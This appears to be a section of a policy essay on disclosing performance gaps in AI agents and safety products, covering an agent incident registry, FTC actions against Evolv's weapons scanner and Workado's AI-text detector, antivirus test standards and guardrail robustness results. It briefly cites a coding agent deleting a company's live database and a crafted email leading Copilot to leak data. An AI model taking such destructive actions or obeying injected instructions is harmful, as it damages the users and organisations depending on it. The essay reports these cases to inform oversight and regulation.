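Some gaps become public only after they cause a failure, or after a researcher shows that they could. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public disclosures from 2022 to 2026 about AI agents, each with a permanent identifier and a quotation from its source. It merges reports of the same event, so a widely covered failure counts once.

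The registry separates real harm, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database, from demonstrated weaknesses, such as researchers showing that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer in the Copilot case.

In the whole catalogue, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involved real harm. This share depends on the mix of record types, so it is not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations account for 285 records and only five cases of harm, while attacks in the wild and accidents account for the other 202 records and 179 cases. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations next year, the share would fall to about 27% even if no agent became safer.

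Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry cannot provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many times the agents ran without an incident. Twenty recorded failures could come from a thousand runs or a billion. A developer may have many records because its product is dangerous, because its product is popular, or because it reports honestly. A public register of AI gaps that counted entries per company would have the same problem, and ranking developers by that count would penalize those that searched hardest for gaps.

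The registry is more useful for finding what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. All of them involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve categories of attack surface. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as the deleted database. A regulator could use records like these to update the minimum list of failures that developers must test for, then get failure rates from the developers' own tests, where the number of attempts is known.

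## Vendors of safety products: the Evolv weapons scanner and AI filters

The laws on frontier developers don't cover most companies that sell filters and detectors, and few journalists report on these companies. Their customers rely on the detection rate in the sales material. When the product fails, the people harmed are often those who did not choose it, such as a school's pupils or a chatbot's users.

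Customers see what a weapons scanner or AI filter flags, but usually not what it misses. Nobody knows how many knives the scanners missed in Rockford, Illinois, where a school district spent more than $2.5 million on them for five high schools. The scanners detected five knives and repeatedly flagged harmless items, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

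The scanners came from Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Evolv over its advertising and settled the case the same day.

### What Evolv advertised and what its scanners missed

Evolv Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through it. Evolv promoted it as an AI weapons detector, better than a metal detector. According to the FTC, the company claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70%. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, a speaker recalled Evolv's chief executive saying it had signatures for "every weapon in the world". The FTC, in a complaint quoted by EFF, called the difference from a metal detector "solely a marketing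 distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the injured student sued Evolv. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A detection rate for this product therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate.

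Evolv had evidence of the problem with knives before the stabbing. In 2021 a university centre for sports security tested Express at a stadium in Ohio. Evolv released a fairly favourable 25-page report in 2022 but withheld a 52-page version, which became public only because somebody released it by mistake in response to a records request. According to NBC Chicago, the longer report showed that Express missed two very small handguns on two attempts and detected only 58% of knives.

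Evolv had called the tester "fully independent". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv helped to design the test, worked with the tester to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at the tester's conferences. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

If the 58% rate had applied in Rockford, where five knives were found, three or four others would probably have got through. The true number could be quite different, because the settings and the knives were not the same.

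A school could have discovered a gap this large in an afternoon by carrying a knife through the scanner ten times. If each pass is independent, a scanner that detects 58% of knives has a 0.4% chance of catching all ten. Evolv says it has consistently encouraged customers to test its products, but an outside tester on The Capitol Forum's call said that Evolv had refused to let it test the scanners, which were available only from Evolv.

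### The settlement and how schools responded

The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, test results and other aspects of performance. Evolv can still make claims on these subjects if it has reliable evidence for them.

The order includes no fine or refunds. Ferguson notes that the Supreme Court has ruled out using this type of suit to recover money for past violations. The order instead required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days. Ferguson thought even this was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority, and another commissioner, Holyoak, dissented from this requirement because it rewrote existing contracts.

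The offer covered schools that signed up between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before signing up, had bought 15 or more, or had added scanners after more than 45 days of use. The FTC may have assumed that these customers could judge the product for themselves, but a trial reveals missed weapons only if somebody deliberately carries weapons through.

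Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, giving up 24 of 237 scanners, while four bought more. This response shows little about what schools would do if a vendor told them about a specific gap, because the notice, whose wording the order fixed, told them only that "some of our marketing claims about Evolv Express were misleading". It did not mention knives or the 58% rate.

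Public information about a gap may not deter buyers either. The longer test report had been online for about a year when the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, agreed to pay $11.7 million for Evolv scanners. The district may have known about the report and bought the scanners anyway.

Investors reached a $15 million settlement with Evolv over claims that it had overstated the scanners' effectiveness and improperly recorded some revenue, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. By comparison, the cancelled school contracts were worth about $445,000 a year. Investor lawsuits may therefore deter a listed company more than the FTC does, but many small filter vendors have no public shareholders to sue them.

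### Workado's claim of 98% accuracy

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text and advertised it as 98% accurate across many kinds of writing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) puts the tool's accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text at about 53%. Workado had said the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the tool had been trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT's output, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

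Even the 53% figure is incomplete. The FTC's analysis describes it as the share of AI-generated text that the tool identified, but an FTC press release calls it accuracy on general content. If the first description is right, readers also need to know how often the tool flagged human writing as AI-generated. A detector that catches 53% of AI text is useful if it never flags human writing, but worthless if it flags 53% of that too.

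The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness. Workado must also keep for five years any tests that contradict its claims, and produce its records within ten days if the FTC asks. It does not have to show those tests to customers.

The FTC's earlier analysis described a provision that would also have required Workado to post a statement of the evidence for each claim on its website. The final order has no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to it. The FTC did not explain the difference, and told commenters that it was issuing the order "without any modifications".

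The FTC also rejected two suggestions from outside groups. EPIC (2025), a privacy research centre, wanted Workado to submit its tool to independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same, and for Workado to publish the tool's effectiveness on its website. The FTC replied that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were sufficient. These may be enough to stop false advertising, but they leave customers without the test results.

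### What a ban on false claims leaves out

The FTC could challenge a vendor that advertised the ten-family filter as blocking "98% of harmful requests". Advertising it as "designed to help block many harmful requests" would be true but nearly useless. The vendor could also advertise the 98% figure for only the seven strong families.

Evolv's recent marketing has moved in this direction. Its brochure *A Dignified, Layered Approach to School Security Screening* (2026) describes Express as able to "distinguish between many potential threats and many everyday items" and advertises more than 500 firearms screened daily. Even an accurate count of weapons found gives no information about the weapons missed.

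A sales brief from Evolv (2026) acknowledges that cluttered bags can trigger more alerts. Evolv had a commercial reason to disclose this gap, because the same brief promotes a companion bag scanner. Customers would also have noticed the extra alerts themselves.

DataGuidance's *USA* notes that deception can include leaving out a material fact, and the FTC used this principle when it accused Evolv of hiding its part in the stadium test. But that omission made a specific statement misleading, that the tester was independent. The FTC has less basis for a deception case against a vendor that says very little.

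The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, which cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In 1984 it found that the tractor maker International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray from the tank. The same reasoning might cover a vendor that hides a dangerous gap in a filter. EPIC asked the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, but the FTC declined. Such cases also come after the harm, or at least after the sale, whereas a duty to disclose gaps would apply before the customer signs.

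### Announcing tests in advance in the antivirus industry

Antivirus companies have partly addressed selective testing. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing laboratories, adopted its Testing Protocol Standard in 2018. A laboratory that follows the standard publishes a notice and a test plan before testing, including its methods and who is funding the test. Vendors may comment on the plan and dispute the results. AMTSO then states publicly whether the test complied.

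The standard is voluntary. Well-known laboratories such as AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and SE Labs have used it. Another laboratory, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and three vendors in 2018, alleging that they had conspired to avoid testers that did not follow the standard. NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019, so no court decided whether vendors had misused the standard. Still, a body that vendors help to run could plausibly favour tests that suit them.

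AMTSO's experience shows that competing companies can work with public test plans. It is much less clear whether the plans led to more honest reporting, because nobody seems to have audited the results the way researchers have audited clinical trials. The standard also binds laboratories rather than vendors, so a vendor can still publish only the best of its private tests.

Under such a standard, Evolv could still have commented on the design of the stadium test, but the public would have known about the plan. If the plan had listed knives, readers of the short report could have asked for the knife results. A version of the standard for AI filters would need to cover tests that vendors commission or run themselves, because many of the figures in their marketing come from those tests.

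### Vendors' figures and independent tests

EPIC cites two other vendors whose figures, like those of Evolv and Workado, have looked worse under outside scrutiny: the gunshot detection company Flock Safety and the health software company Epic, which is unrelated to EPIC.

| Product | Vendor's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express | Detects all weapons | Detected 58% of knives |
| Workado's AI-text detector | 98% accurate | About 53% accurate on non-academic AI text |
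| Flock Safety's gunshot detector | 90% accurate | 34% confirmed false positives over about six months |
| Epic's sepsis predictor | 76–83% | 63%, and missed 67% of sepsis cases |

These cases attracted attention from regulators, researchers or journalists, so they are probably worse than average. The figures are also not all measured the same way. EPIC calls the 63% for sepsis "accuracy", but it measures how well the system ranks patients by risk, and guessing would score 50%.

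AI filters also do worse on new tests than on familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters, from companies including Meta, Google and IBM, on 1,445 prompts. An Alibaba filter had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones.

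Those three figures imply that about 90% of the prompts came from public benchmarks, which is why the overall score looked so good. Vendors often report results on public benchmarks, and a filter may have been trained on similar prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, but an IBM filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Newer filters may do better, but a buyer would still want to know which prompts the vendor used and whether the filter could have been trained on them.

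### Should the duty fall on the vendor, the customer or both?

The vendor usually knows most about how the product performs in tests, so it should have the main duty to disclose gaps. If the product has adjustable sensitivity, the vendor would need to report detection and false alarm rates at each setting. It should also list what it has not tested, because a school or small business is unlikely to write hundreds of harmful prompts to test a filter itself.

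The vendor may itself depend on another company. Workado took its model from Hugging Face, CyberScoop reported. A model developer can help a vendor avoid false claims by stating what the model's training data covered, but the vendor still has to test the product for the use it advertises.

Some failures arise only after the customer installs the product. Four Baltimore teenagers are suing Omnilert, the school system and the police because officers handcuffed them after Omnilert's AI video system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes their lawsuit, which alleges that somebody had cancelled the alert more than ten minutes before officers arrived, but that the officers had not seen the cancellation. Disclosing Omnilert's false alarm rate would not have revealed that problem.

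It can also be hard to tell whether a detector missed a weapon or staff failed to act on its alarm. After a student brought a gun into a Michigan high school in October 2026, the district said that its weapon detectors had not gone off, while the student claimed that they had (Symonds, 2026, *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm*). A reliable log could settle the question.

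Evolv says that screening outcomes "remain the responsibility of the venue". This is fair for staffing and settings, which the venue controls, but less fair for a gap that the vendor knows about and the venue does not.

The customer should therefore have a narrower duty. It should record the settings it uses, check that staff respond properly to alerts, report failures to the vendor, and tell its own users about limits that affect them. A school could tell parents that its scanners miss some knives without publishing which ones. If the customer changes the product enough that the vendor's results no longer apply, it should test the new configuration or disclose that it is untested. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal that designers calculate error rates and deployers publish them would fit a large company better than a school, which may have nobody able to interpret the figures. For small customers,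 the vendor could write the public notice and let the customer add its own settings.
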